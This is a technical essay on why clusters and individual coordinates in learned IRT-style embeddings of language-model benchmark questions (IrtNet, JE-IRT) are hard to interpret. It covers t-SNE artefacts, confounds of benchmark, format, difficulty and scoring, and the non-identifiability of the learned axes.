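Researchers add the colours to a t-SNE plot after the positions are calculated, and colouring by benchmark shows only whether neighbouring questions come from the same benchmark. Colouring by any other property that all of a benchmark's questions share would look just as tidy. For example, PIQA questions all have two options and Social IQA questions all have three, so colouring by the number of options would also give each cluster a single colour. Colouring by the benchmark's average accuracy, or by the skill it was meant to test, would do the same. Only a property that varies within a benchmark, such as whether an MMLU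 question needs a calculation, can help to distinguish skill, format and difficulty.

The choice of labels can also make a debatable grouping look natural. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) recall a plot of whole genomes made with UMAP, a method closely related to t-SNE, and coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that its neat clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

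### Checks that should accompany a plot

De Bodt and colleagues defend these plots as tools for exploration, like a microscope or a telescope. In their own research, such plots have unexpectedly revealed clusters of retracted papers and mislabelled or duplicated samples. They also point out that clustering algorithms are criticised less, although these algorithms arguably distort data more by forcing every point into a discrete group. When they plotted 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, t-SNE produced separate clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics, while PCA showed no clear groups. But De Bodt and colleagues insist that a plot can only suggest a hypothesis, which researchers must then test by other means. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*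 (2025) found that researchers frequently use plots of this general kind to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore.

For question vectors, the obvious test is still to count each question's neighbours from the same benchmark in the original space. The count needs a baseline because large benchmarks supply many neighbours by chance. If MMLU makes up 40 percent of the questions, about 40 percent of an MMLU question's neighbours would come from MMLU by chance.

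The silhouette score, also computed in the original space, provides the information that the plot loses. It needs to be read alongside the neighbour count, because in the shifted example the silhouette is only 0.04 even though every neighbour is correct. Yao and colleagues report silhouettes for JE-IRT's vectors of MMLU questions, which they divided into between 37 and 87 clusters using k-means, an algorithm for finding compact groups. The scores were low at every setting, even though the groups were derived from the vectors themselves. They conclude that the space doesn't divide into sharply separated clusters.

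Some directions of α have no effect on IrtNet's predictions. One could therefore compute both measures on each question's 112 values of α·θ, one for each language model, instead of on α itself. The result would depend only on differences that affect the predicted answers.

The report should show several versions of the plot, with different starting arrangements and perplexities. Linderman and Steinerberger show that a standard program with a random start can draw a straight line as a tangle that later steps never undo. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, argue that for radially symmetric data there are infinitely many arrangements where the optimization can stop, some showing clusters that aren't in the data. Their full proof depends on two conjectures. Perplexity matters most for small benchmarks. If a benchmark has 20 questions on the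 plot and the perplexity is 50, each question must have some neighbours from other benchmarks.

Agreement across repeated runs is not enough to show that clusters are real. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets. On some, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. But on a plain Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters, the runs agreed almost perfectly and all showed the same spurious dense patches. To counter this, they leave out some points or add a little noise before each run. Noise of 1 to 5 percent reduced such artefacts without greatly affecting the quality of the plots.

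A t-SNE plot coloured by benchmark should appear beside copies of the same plot coloured by answer format, by the share of models that failed each question, and by skill. The skill labels should come from people who haven't seen the plot. Colour can easily mislead readers, so each labelling also needs a count of how often neighbouring questions in the original space share a label. For skill, the count should include only neighbours from other benchmarks, so that questions can't match just because they come from the same benchmark.

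## Benchmark identity and skill demand as explanations of the same clusters

Even if a neighbour count in all 232 dimensions confirmed that IrtNet's discrimination vectors cluster by benchmark, it would not show why. Questions in the same benchmark tend to share a topic, a style of wording, an answer format, a rough level of difficulty, and a scoring program with its own mistakes, and they often share a skill. Any of these could produce a cluster, and several probably contribute at once. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by using questions for which the explanations predict different neighbours.

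### What each cause predicts

If the clusters come from topic and wording, they should already exist in the text encoder's raw output, before any training on answers. They should also change when the encoder changes, and be missing from a free fit, which doesn't use the text. Yao and colleagues trained JE-IRT on the same answers with two encoders, ModernBERT-Large and all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet for short), which IrtNet also uses. The mean direction of the PIQA questions has a cosine of 0.71 with the mean direction of all the other benchmarks under ModernBERT, but 0.17 under MPNet. Rotating the axes leaves cosines unchanged, so a rotation can't explain the difference. PIQA's position evidently depended largely on the encoder, or on chance variation between training runs, rather than on the answers alone.

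If answer format explains the clusters, they should cut across topics. Multiple-choice questions on medicine and logic should fall close together, and adding four options to a math problem should change its position. The grouping can also depend on which answer is correct. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, and otherwise the first always answers yes and the second always answers no. On questions whose correct answer is yes, the first model scores 100 percent and the second scores 40. On the rest, the scores are reversed. A fitted dimension would reliably separate the questions by their correct answer, regardless of topic.

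Average difficulty can't fully explain the clusters. MedMCQA and GSM8K both average 42 percent accuracy in Chen and colleagues' table, but in JE-IRT with MPNet, MedMCQA's mean direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the other benchmarks, and GSM8K's has 0.52. Difficulty may still contribute, even though JE-IRT is supposed to represent it by a question vector's length, not its direction. If typical accuracy on PIQA is around 78 percent, as in the same table, a typical model's projection has to exceed the length of a PIQA vector by about 1.3. Lengths can't be negative, so only the direction can produce that difference. PIQA may therefore point away from the other benchmarks partly because it is easy.

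If scoring errors cause the clusters, regrading the same outputs should change them. None of the other explanations predicts this, because regrading doesn't alter the questions or the models' outputs. Zhuang and colleagues scored all ten benchmarks with lm-evaluation-harness, but the package doesn't apply the same rule to every benchmark. According to its *scoring and metrics* page, multiple-choice tasks get an accuracy score automatically, whereas the person setting up a free-form task has to choose a metric, such as exact match. A badly chosen metric could therefore cause scoring errors on just one benchmark.

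If questions cluster by the skill they require, questions from different benchmarks should be neighbours when they share a skill, and questions within a benchmark should separate when they don't, as with MMLU's calculation and recall questions. Some calculation questions from other subjects score high on JE-IRT's arithmetic direction, which is a sign of clustering by skill.

The prediction is hard to test because skills are unevenly spread across benchmarks. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, had a language model list the skills needed for 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, then merged the lists into 100 skills. Only 30 of these skills are confined to one benchmark, but others nearly are. Of the 451 questions in the quadratic formula group, 429 come from the MATH benchmark, and 414 of the 418 questions in the word count group come from IFEval, a test of instruction following.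 A vector that encoded only a question's benchmark would therefore appear to measure either skill very well.

### Clusters in fits that use only the answers

A free fit rules out the text encoder as the cause of the clusters. Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022) used free fits in *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset NLP Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, before the current work on large language models. They had seven systems' answers to 24,620 sentiment questions, which ask whether a review is positive, negative or neutral, and to 63,018 inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The sentiment questions came from five datasets and the inference questions from eight. The researchers fitted versions of the two-parameter model with three to eight dimensions to each set of answers, then plotted the fitted difficulties and discriminations with t-SNE.

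They expected questions from the same dataset to cluster together, but saw no distinct clusters when they coloured the plots by dataset. Colouring by correct label showed much clearer clusters, for both tasks and in every version they tried.

The large number of questions makes this result look stronger than it is. Seven right-or-wrong marks allow at most 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so each pattern that occurs covers at least 192 sentiment questions on average. Questions with the same pattern give the fitting program the same evidence, so their vectors can differ only through noise in the fitting. The five-dimensional version also estimates ten numbers for each question, five for difficulty and five for discrimination, from those seven marks.

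One of the seven systems was a baseline that always answered "positive". It was right on every positive review and wrong on all the others, so its row of the response matrix only records whether each review is positive. A positive review therefore can't have the same pattern of right and wrong answers as a negative or neutral one. Any formula that fits the matrix well will separate the positive reviews from the rest, even if the six real models are equally accurate on every label. The baseline fails on both negative and neutral reviews, so the separation between those two groups must come from the other six models, some of which may favor one label when their confidence is low.

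The lack of clusters by dataset is also less surprising than Rodriguez and colleagues found it. All five sentiment datasets require the same judgement and use the same three labels, so their questions should mix whether clusters reflect skill or format. Differences in topic and wording would separate the datasets only if the vectors were computed from text. The result is therefore little evidence of how questions from benchmarks as different as PIQA and GSM8K would cluster.

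In another experiment in the same paper, Rodriguez and colleagues trained BERT, a text encoder, to predict the difficulty and discrimination of each sentiment question from its wording. After this training, BERT's vectors grouped by label, which they had not done before. This is relevant to IrtNet because it shows that training on answers can produce clusters that the raw text vectors don't have, and that those clusters need not correspond to skills.

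The grouping by correct answer also appears in a later study of far more language models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyses 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its statistical model, the latent space item response model, places every language model and every question on a map, and the chance of a correct answer falls as the distance between the two grows. With 1,348 models, the limit of 128 patterns no longer applies, and no single constant baseline could dominate the fit. Nearby questions on the map still often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No".

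The paper then compares ways of presenting and scoring the options on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. Questions with the same correct answer grouped together more strongly when the scoring used the option labels (such as A, B, C and D) than when it used the text of the options. The questions cover the same topics and require the same knowledge in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that answer format by itself can make questions neighbours.

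Habits of this kind could also explain the results on two Social IQA questions that Yao and colleagues discuss. One asks how you would describe Sydney, who has set Skylar's phone on the edge of a desk, and the other asks the same about Riley, who watches Jesse warily because he looks different from her. JE-IRT gives the questions vectors that point in opposite directions, and most of the 112 models answered exactly one of the two questions correctly. Yao and colleagues tentatively suggest a trade-off between abilities. But models score close to chance on Social IQA, and models that favour particular option positions would produce much the same pattern if the two correct options were in different positions.

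### Math word problems and the ASDiv cluster

Yao and colleagues summarise the directions of JE-IRT's question vectors with two cosines per benchmark. The first is the average cosine between a benchmark's question vectors and their mean direction, which measures how tightly the vectors cluster. The second is the cosine between that mean direction and the mean direction of all other benchmarks combined.

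| Benchmark | Own mean (MPNet) | Other benchmarks (MPNet) | Own mean (ModernBERT) | Other benchmarks (ModernBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LogiQA | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MathQA | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Social IQA | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPQA | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
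| ASDiv | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| PIQA | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

For comparison, the average cosine between a question and the mean of all questions is 0.78 with MPNet and 0.86 with ModernBERT. Most benchmarks are compact relative to the whole set, but five of them also point in nearly the same direction as the rest of the questions.

The most informative comparison is among the three benchmarks of math word problems. MathQA is aligned with most of the other benchmarks, while GSM8K and ASDiv point elsewhere with both encoders. If either skill or similar wording determined the directions, all three should lie together.

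Yao and colleagues don't report cosines between pairs of benchmarks, but rough limits on the angles between them can be worked out from other figures in the paper. With MPNet, the angle between a benchmark's mean direction and the mean of the other benchmarks is about 15 degrees for MathQA, 15 for LogiQA and 59 for GSM8K. The other benchmarks contain nearly the same questions in each case, so MathQA must be at least about 40 degrees from GSM8K and within about 30 degrees of LogiQA. JE-IRT therefore places MathQA's word problems closer to LogiQA's deductions from a passage than to GSM8K's word problems. The same is true with ModernBERT.

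MathQA is multiple choice, like LogiQA and MedMCQA, whereas GSM8K and ASDiv require the model to produce a number. So format explains this arrangement better than topic, wording or skill does. It doesn't explain the whole table, because PIQA and GPQA are also multiple choice and still stand apart when the encoder is MPNet.

The vectors learned for language models give some evidence of a shared skill. Zhuang and colleagues learned model vectors with and without the GSM8K answers and used them to predict each model's accuracy on MathQA. Including GSM8K lowered the squared error, summed over 100 random splits of the models, by 0.271. Apparently, models that do well on GSM8K tend to do well on MathQA in a way that the remaining benchmarks don't fully capture. The reason could be mathematical skill or similar training data. Either way, the two benchmarks share something that the mean directions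 of their questions don't show.

ASDiv is the hardest benchmark to reconcile with reading clusters as skills. Its question vectors form one of the tightest groups in the table with MPNet, but one of the looser ones with ModernBERT. Yao and colleagues suggest that low accuracy explains the grouping. Models average only about 4 percent on ASDiv, so JE-IRT predicts that nearly every model will fail nearly every problem. The group could also naturally be read as an arithmetic cluster, because its questions need elementary arithmetic.

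Chen and colleagues' router could not have reached 66.7 percent on ASDiv if success were random, although they suspect that the ASDiv scores are noise. The 112 models average 4 percent, which is equivalent to about four and a half perfect scores in total, so at most about seven models can average 66.7 percent, and only if all the others score zero. A few models doing well while the rest get almost nothing right is a strong, regular pattern that any method fitted to the answers will learn.

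If the pattern reflected arithmetic, models that do well on ASDiv should also be good at other mathematics. Zhuang and colleagues tested a similar prediction. For each of ten benchmarks, they learned model vectors from the other nine, used them to predict the models' accuracies on the tenth, and checked whether the predicted ranking agreed with the real one. Over 100 random splits of the models, the agreement was statistically significant 100 times for MathQA and 93 times for GSM8K. For ASDiv it was significant 6 times, close to the 5 or so expected by chance at the 5 percent level.

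This test has little power when most scores are close to zero, because small accidents then determine the ranking. There is also slight evidence of a mathematical component, since adding MathQA to the training data lowered the squared error on ASDiv by 0.190 over the 100 splits. Still, a scoring fault fits the figures better than a lack of arithmetic skill. For example, if the scoring program accepted only a number at the start of the output, a model that wrote out its steps first would always fail, however good its arithmetic. Looking for correct numbers in a sample of the rejected outputs could test this explanation.

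### How much benchmark identity explains

Yao and colleagues also compared EmbedLLM with several simple rules that predict the models' answers to the test questions without question vectors.

| Prediction rule | Answers predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| The same prediction for every model and question | 63.40 |
| Majority result for each model | 63.59 |
| Majority result for each benchmark | 71.09 |
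| Results on the most similar questions, by text | 71.52 |
| EmbedLLM | 74.09 |

Predicting from a question's benchmark label alone scores 7.7 points higher than a constant prediction. EmbedLLM, which represents each model with a vector of 252 numbers, scores another 3.0 points higher, so the label gives about 72 percent of EmbedLLM's improvement. The label-based rule makes the same prediction for all 112 models, so in effect it uses only whether the benchmark is hard or easy. JE-IRT beats EmbedLLM's score with as few as 16 dimensions, but that score is not far above the label-based rule's.

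Percentages like these are a coarse measure because they don't change when a better vector correctly raises a predicted probability from 0.6 to 0.9. It would also help to use a more demanding baseline that predicts each model's majority result on each benchmark separately. This baseline needs only 1,120 predictions and uses nothing about individual questions, so any improvement over it by EmbedLLM or JE-IRT would have to come from differences between questions in the same benchmark.

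Routing is a better test of whether the vectors contain information about different abilities, because a router compares models on the same question, so difficulty shared by all models cancels out. The best single model answers 55.58 percent of the test questions correctly. Choosing the best model for each benchmark raises this to 61.95 percent, and JE-IRT reaches 64.33 percent with MPNet and 65.17 percent with ModernBERT. The benchmark label therefore accounts for 73 percent of JE-IRT's gain over the single model with MPNet and 66 percent with ModernBERT.

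The rest of the gain amounts to 71 questions out of 3,000 with one encoder and 97 with the other. Yao and colleagues rightly point out that JE-IRT achieves this without being told which benchmark each question comes from. But the gain doesn't have to reflect skills, because a router could also improve by sending MMLU's law questions to one model and its chemistry questions to another. Comparing JE-IRT with a router that picks the best model for each MMLU subject would show how much of the advantage remains.

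IrtNet's 72.2 percent, which is only slightly above the benchmark vote, isn't comparable with the results in the table above because it was measured on Chen and colleagues' merged answers, which are harder to predict. EmbedLLM drops to 70.6 percent on those answers, and a nearest-neighbour rule gets only 64.7 percent.

The benchmark vote would also be less accurate. Average accuracy on MMLU is 53 percent in the merged data, so the vote would predict only 53 percent of the MMLU answers correctly, and MMLU makes up about two fifths of the questions. Across all the benchmarks, its accuracy would probably be in the low 60s. IrtNet may therefore improve on the benchmark label by about ten points, much more than a careless comparison suggests. How much of this gain comes from subjects within MMLU, and how much from skills, is again unknown.

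Arda and colleagues looked for the remainder directly, using data from 3,811 models on the five benchmarks they had labelled by skill. They estimated each model's ability at each skill, then measured how well that estimate predicts the model's accuracy on new questions for the skill, controlling for other information about the model. They used a partial correlation, averaged over the 41 skills with at least ten new questions.

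After removing each model's overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35. Shuffling the new questions among skills within each benchmark still gave a correlation of 0.22, so much of the apparent skill information was information about benchmarks. After removing each model's accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, the correlation was 0.135, compared with −0.02 for shuffled skills, so the estimates contain some information beyond benchmark scores. But the five benchmarks divide into 38 subtasks, and after removing accuracy on each of these, the correlation was only 0.021.

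The last figure is consistent with the skills being real. A subtask usually consists of similar questions in a single format, so subtracting a model's subtask accuracy removes the effect of skill along with that of format. When skill and format rarely vary separately in the data, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

### The same problems in two formats

Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that varies benchmark format and skill demand separately. A researcher could write each of a few hundred arithmetic word problems twice, once in GSM8K's format, with a written-out solution, and once in MMLU's, with four lettered options. The same models would answer both versions, along with ordinary GSM8K problems and ordinary MMLU recall questions. The researcher could then check whether the vectors of the lettered arithmetic problems lie closer to those of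 the GSM8K problems or the MMLU recall questions.

| Cause of the clusters | Free fit | Fit that uses a text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and wording | No clusters | Next to the written versions |
| Answer format | With the MMLU recall questions, perhaps grouped by correct letter | The same, if the encoder's input shows the format |
| Average difficulty | Next to any questions with the same average accuracy | The same |
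| Scoring errors | Away from the written versions until someone regrades the outputs | The same |
| Shared skill | Next to the written versions | Next to the written versions |

The two versions of the cookie problem are nearly identical as text, so with a text encoder, the wording and skill explanations predict the same result. Only a method that fits each question's dimensions freely, rather than computing them from its text, can separate the two explanations. IrtNet and JE-IRT could not separate them with these problems, no matter how many models one tested.

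The lettered problems might also move towards MMLU just because guessing makes them easier. The 112 models average 42 percent on GSM8K. If they solved the same share of the lettered problems and guessed among four options on the rest, they would average about 57 percent, close to their 53 percent on MMLU. To avoid this effect, one could compare only the problems with about the same average accuracy in both versions.

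The skill explanation could still hold if the two versions separate, because the lettered version may demand a different skill. A model that chooses a letter immediately must divide 96 by 16 without writing anything down, and Cobbe and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can do much worse without its written steps. Letting the models write out their steps in both versions would remove most of this ambiguity, although a model could still use the options to rule out absurd answers.

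Translation comes fairly close to this experiment because it changes a question's wording but not the underlying problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits separate one-dimensional models for each language on MMLU and on MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems in several languages. The rank correlation between questions' discrimination in one language and in another is only about 0.10. On MGSM, difficulty at least follows a recognisable pattern, with the European languages close together and Telugu and Swahili furthest from the rest.

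If discrimination measured the skills a problem requires, one would expect it to change less than this under translation. But solving a problem in Telugu also requires knowing Telugu. Discrimination is also hard to estimate, so the correlation might be low even between two fits in the same language. Fitting the English questions twice, each time with a different half of the models, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

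## Why a single learned coordinate has no fixed meaning

The numbers in a question's discrimination vector depend on where the training program happened to place the axes, and infinitely many placements are compatible with the models' answers. A single number therefore can't be assumed to measure a skill, even if an experiment showed that questions requiring the same skill cluster together whatever their format. Chen and colleagues nevertheless interpret the numbers one at a time, treating a high value in a dimension as a strong demand for one ability.

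### Different axes, same predictions

IrtNet's predictions depend on α and θ only through the dot product α·θ. Take any invertible matrix M, which is a reversible rule for replacing each entry of a vector with a weighted sum of its entries. Multiply every ability vector by M and every discrimination vector by the inverse transpose of M, written M⁻ᵀ. Then

(M⁻ᵀα)·(Mθ) = αᵀM⁻¹Mθ = α·θ

and every predicted probability stays the same. The matrix can rotate the axes, stretch them, reorder them or blend them. IrtNet can represent all of these alternatives exactly, because it stores each θ as a list of free numbers and computes α with a linear layer, which can absorb any matrix. The loss that Chen and colleagues minimise depends only on the predictions, so all the alternatives fit equally well. "Dimension 17" is therefore not a fact about the data unless something else fixes the axes.

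In this example, two questions have α₁ = (1, 1) and α₂ = (1, −1), and a language model has θ = (1, 0.5). The table describes them with four sets of axes.

| Change to the discrimination vectors | α₁ | α₂ | θ | α₁·θ | α₂·θ | Cosine of α₁ and α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rescaled by (1/2, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | (2, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.88 |
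| Rescaled by (2, 1/2) | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (1.41, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (1.06, −0.35) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, both questions have a 1 in the first dimension, so they seem to require the first ability equally. After the rotation, the second question has a 0 there and seems not to require it at all. Yet if β is zero for both questions, the model's chance of success is 0.82 on the first question and 0.62 on the second in every row.

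The signs are also arbitrary. Multiplying the second entry of every vector in the last row by −1 changes α₂ to (0, 1.41) and θ to (1.06, 0.35), again without changing any prediction, so a high value in some dimension of α could equally have been a low one.

Stretching the axes can change the distances between questions, while rotations and sign changes preserve them. With a third question, α₃ = (3, 1), α₁ is at distance 2 from both of the others on the original axes. Rescaling by (1/2, 2) puts it at distance 1 from α₃ and 4 from α₂, and rescaling by (2, 1/2) does the reverse. Nearest neighbours, silhouette scores and t-SNE plots can all change as a result. Although the scaling affects how distinct groups of questions look, a stretch can't make two different vectors identical, and if a flat boundary separates two groups before the stretch, some flat boundary will still separate them afterwards.

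The learned dimensions change from one training run to the next. Arda and colleagues trained IrtNet repeatedly on the answers of 3,811 language models and compared the ability vectors from different runs, one dimension at a time. With 232 dimensions, the average correlation was 0.00. Rotating one run's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible raised it to 0.43. With 512 and 1,024 dimensions, the correlations after rotation were only 0.17 and 0.10.

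The runs may have learned the same things despite the remaining disagreement. Stretching one axis more than another also leaves IrtNet's predictions unchanged, but the alignment allowed only rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale. A fairer test would fit an unrestricted linear map from one run's ability vectors to the other's, using some of the language models, and check it on the rest.

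### Cosines and normalised training

Recommender systems have the same problem with rescaling. They learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, so that their dot product predicts what the user will choose. Engineers often use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how similar the items are. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that these cosines can be arbitrary even when the predictions are not.

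Whether the cosines between item vectors are arbitrary depends on how the training rule penalises large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item vectors, one can stretch a dimension of the item vectors and shrink the same dimension of the user vectors to match, without changing the fit or the penalty. In an extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, stretching changes the total penalty. Only rotations then leave both the fit and the penalty unchanged, and rotations don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity.

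They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of one fitted model gave very different results for which items were similar.

The proofs cover linear models, but the argument also applies to IrtNet, because the function σ acts on a dot product that the rescaling leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues' loss includes no penalty on either set of vectors, so its value is the same for every scaling. The starting values and the details of the optimiser determine which scaling training ends with.

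*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this result but attributes it to the training rule rather than the cosine. If the program keeps every item vector at length 1 throughout training, a stretch is generally ruled out because it would change those lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training is not enough, because (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) from the table would still have a cosine of −0.88.

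The reply is right about the remedy, but its proof that normalisation rules out every stretch is mistaken. Scaled to length 1, the same two questions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first entries by 1.37 and the second by 0.35 gives roughly (0.97, 0.24) and (0.97, −0.24). Both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.88. A third question at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, because its length would become 1.37. Normalised training therefore removes the rescaling problem only if the questions point in enough different directions. In 256 dimensions, ruling out every stretch takes at least 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 questions, nearly as many as the 35,673 that Chen and colleagues took from EmbedLLM's data.

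JE-IRT's formula divides by the length of the question vector, so its training is normalised. This makes the cosines between its question vectors much better defined than IrtNet's, although a little freedom to stretch may remain. Rotating or reflecting all the question and model vectors together changes neither the projections nor the lengths, so a single entry of a JE-IRT vector has no more meaning than a single entry of IrtNet's α. Bouhsine also notes that no direction on the sphere is privileged.

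### The zero point

The position of zero on the ability axes is also arbitrary. Adding the same vector c to every θ and α·c to each question's β changes no predictions, because the two changes cancel. For example, two questions with α = (1.5, 0.2) and α = (0.2, 1.5) look equally hard if both have β = 1. With c = (2, 0), their difficulties become 4 and 1.4, so the first now looks much harder, although every model's chance of answering each question correctly is the same as before.

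β is really the difficulty for a model located at zero, so it means little until one knows where zero is. The correlation of −0.97 between IrtNet's average β and the benchmarks' average accuracy therefore depends partly on the zero point that training happened to reach.

The lengths of JE-IRT's question vectors can change in the same way, provided none becomes negative. Yao and colleagues found that average accuracy falls almost steadily as length increases, so the zero point in their fits makes length a useful guide to difficulty, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

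### Directions that no model uses

IrtNet uses 232 dimensions for 112 language models, so a question's α can change in at least 120 independent directions without affecting any prediction. Chen and colleagues don't discuss these directions, but their existence follows from the formula. If the ability vectors are the rows of a matrix Θ, a question's predictions depend on α only through Θα. Θ has rank at most 112, so Θn = 0 for at least 120 independent directions n, and adding any multiple of these to α leaves Θα unchanged.

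If the only two models have abilities (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), the third entry of α doesn't affect the predictions, because it is always multiplied by 0. Questions with α = (1.5, 0.2, 0) and α = (1.5, 0.2, 9) therefore have identical predictions if their β is the same, but a plot of α would place them far apart.

The answers barely influence what ends up in these directions. For a single question, the slope of the loss with respect to α is

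Σ (P − y)θ

where the sum runs over the models and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a weighted sum of ability vectors, so plain gradient descent never pushes α in a direction that all of them lack. What α contains there comes mainly from the random starting weights of IrtNet's last layer, applied to the vector h that the network computes from the question's text. (The separation isn't perfect, because the ability vectors move during training and the answers also help to shape h.)

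Random weights can preserve clusters well. When they reduce a long vector to 120 numbers, the squared distance between two questions typically changes by only about 13 percent relative to the other distances. If questions from the same benchmark are close together in h because of their wording, they will probably be close together in the unused directions too. Plotting only the unused part of α would show whether some of the clusters on Chen and colleagues' plot could come from that part. If the benchmarks still formed clusters, those clusters would have no bearing on how well any of the 112 models does.

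JE-IRT predicts best with about 256 dimensions, which leaves at least 144 directions unused. Its formula scales each question's direction to length 1, so the used part determines the length of the unused part, but the unused part can point anywhere within those 144 dimensions. Two questions with identical predictions for every model can therefore have different cosines with a third question. This may be one reason why PIQA's cosine with the other benchmarks was 0.71 with one encoder and 0.17 with the other.

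The models in the data don't use these directions, but a new model's ability vector could point along them. Predictions for that model would then depend on content that the earlier models' answers had hardly tested.

### What can fix the axes

To fix the axes, researchers have to add an assumption beyond the answers themselves. Programs for analysing human tests usually assume that abilities follow a normal distribution. In the standard form, each dimension has mean 0 and variance 1, and the dimensions are uncorrelated. This fixes the location and scale of the ability space but not its orientation, because it spreads abilities equally in every direction. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes such a distribution as typically fixing all three. Penalties on the squared lengths of the vectors can't fix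 the orientation either, because rotation doesn't change lengths. The normal distribution may also describe language models poorly, because many of them are closely related. Cui and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong distribution can bias the estimates for both questions and test-takers.

Another option is to require that the dimensions be uncorrelated across models and that the columns of the table of discriminations be perpendicular. This usually fixes everything except the order and signs of the axes. But Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that the resulting dimensions typically aren't interpretable. The requirement is mathematically convenient, but there's no reason to expect real skills to satisfy it.

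Rotation methods instead choose axes that are easy to interpret, where each question has a few large entries and many close to zero. Varimax, the best-known method, keeps the axes perpendicular and maximises the variance of the squared entries within each dimension, summed over the dimensions. For the questions (1, 1) and (1, −1), all the squared entries are 1, so the variance is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension has squared entries of 2 and 0, with a variance of 1, so varimax selects those axes. Oblimin has a similar goal, but its axes need not be perpendicular, which allows for correlated abilities.

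A sparse solution like this is easier to read, but it is correct only if most questions require few abilities. Suppose a data set contains literature questions, which require only reading, and math word problems, which require reading and arithmetic equally. With reading and arithmetic as the axes, the questions have α = (1, 0) and α = (1, 1). We can also describe the word problems as (0, 1) if we replace the arithmetic ability with the sum of reading and arithmetic. The predictions are the same and every question now needs only one dimension, so a method that favours sparse vectors and permits correlated abilities will tend to choose this version. Its second dimension is the ability to solve math word problems rather than arithmetic, so favouring sparse vectors can make what a benchmark measures look like a single skill.

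Cai and colleagues use anchor benchmarks to fix the axes. They analyse models' scores on 12 benchmarks and assign to each latent dimension some anchors that they assume depend on that dimension alone. They remove the remaining ambiguity by setting the variance of each dimension to 1 and requiring some of the anchors' entries to be non-negative. They prove that, under these constraints, the estimates approach the true values as the number of model families grows.

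The proof assumes that the constraints are true. If GSM8K were the anchor for mathematics, the "mathematics" axis would include everything else that success on GSM8K depends on, such as giving the answer in an accepted form. Each dimension also needs its own anchor, so the ten benchmarks in EmbedLLM could anchor at most ten dimensions, far fewer than IrtNet's 232.

Arda and colleagues' own system decides in advance which questions belong to which named skill, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.96 between runs. This stability doesn't show that the questions were assigned to the right skills, because wrong assignments could also produce stable axes.

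A milder assumption is that having more of an ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer, so every entry of α is zero or positive. With a single dimension, this rules out flipping the sign of every ability and discrimination together. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that the assumption also determines the rank order of the models' abilities and of the questions' discriminations and easiness (roughly, −β). This is true for abilities and discriminations, but the order of easiness also depends on the zero point of the ability scale. If two questions have discriminations of 1 and 2 and easiness values of 0 and 0.5, adding 1 to every ability while keeping the predictions the same changes the easiness values to −1 and −1.5, which reverses their order.

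With several dimensions, non-negativity limits how far the axes can rotate but doesn't fix them, and it doesn't limit stretching at all. For two questions with α = (1.5, 0.2) and α = (0.2, 1.5), the axes can rotate by up to 7.6 degrees either way before an entry becomes negative. The assumption can also be false. A tendency to answer "positive" helps a system on positive reviews and hurts it on all others, so a dimension that captured this tendency would need entries of both signs.

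### What does not depend on the axes

The predicted probabilities are the same for any choice of axes, and so is anything computed from them. Correlating two questions' predicted log-odds, α·θ − β, across the language models is therefore a safe way to compare them. Stretching the axes can change the cosine of two discrimination vectors from −0.88 to 0.88, but it does not change this correlation. Steck and colleagues similarly recommend that recommender systems multiply the learned vectors back together and compare the predictions.

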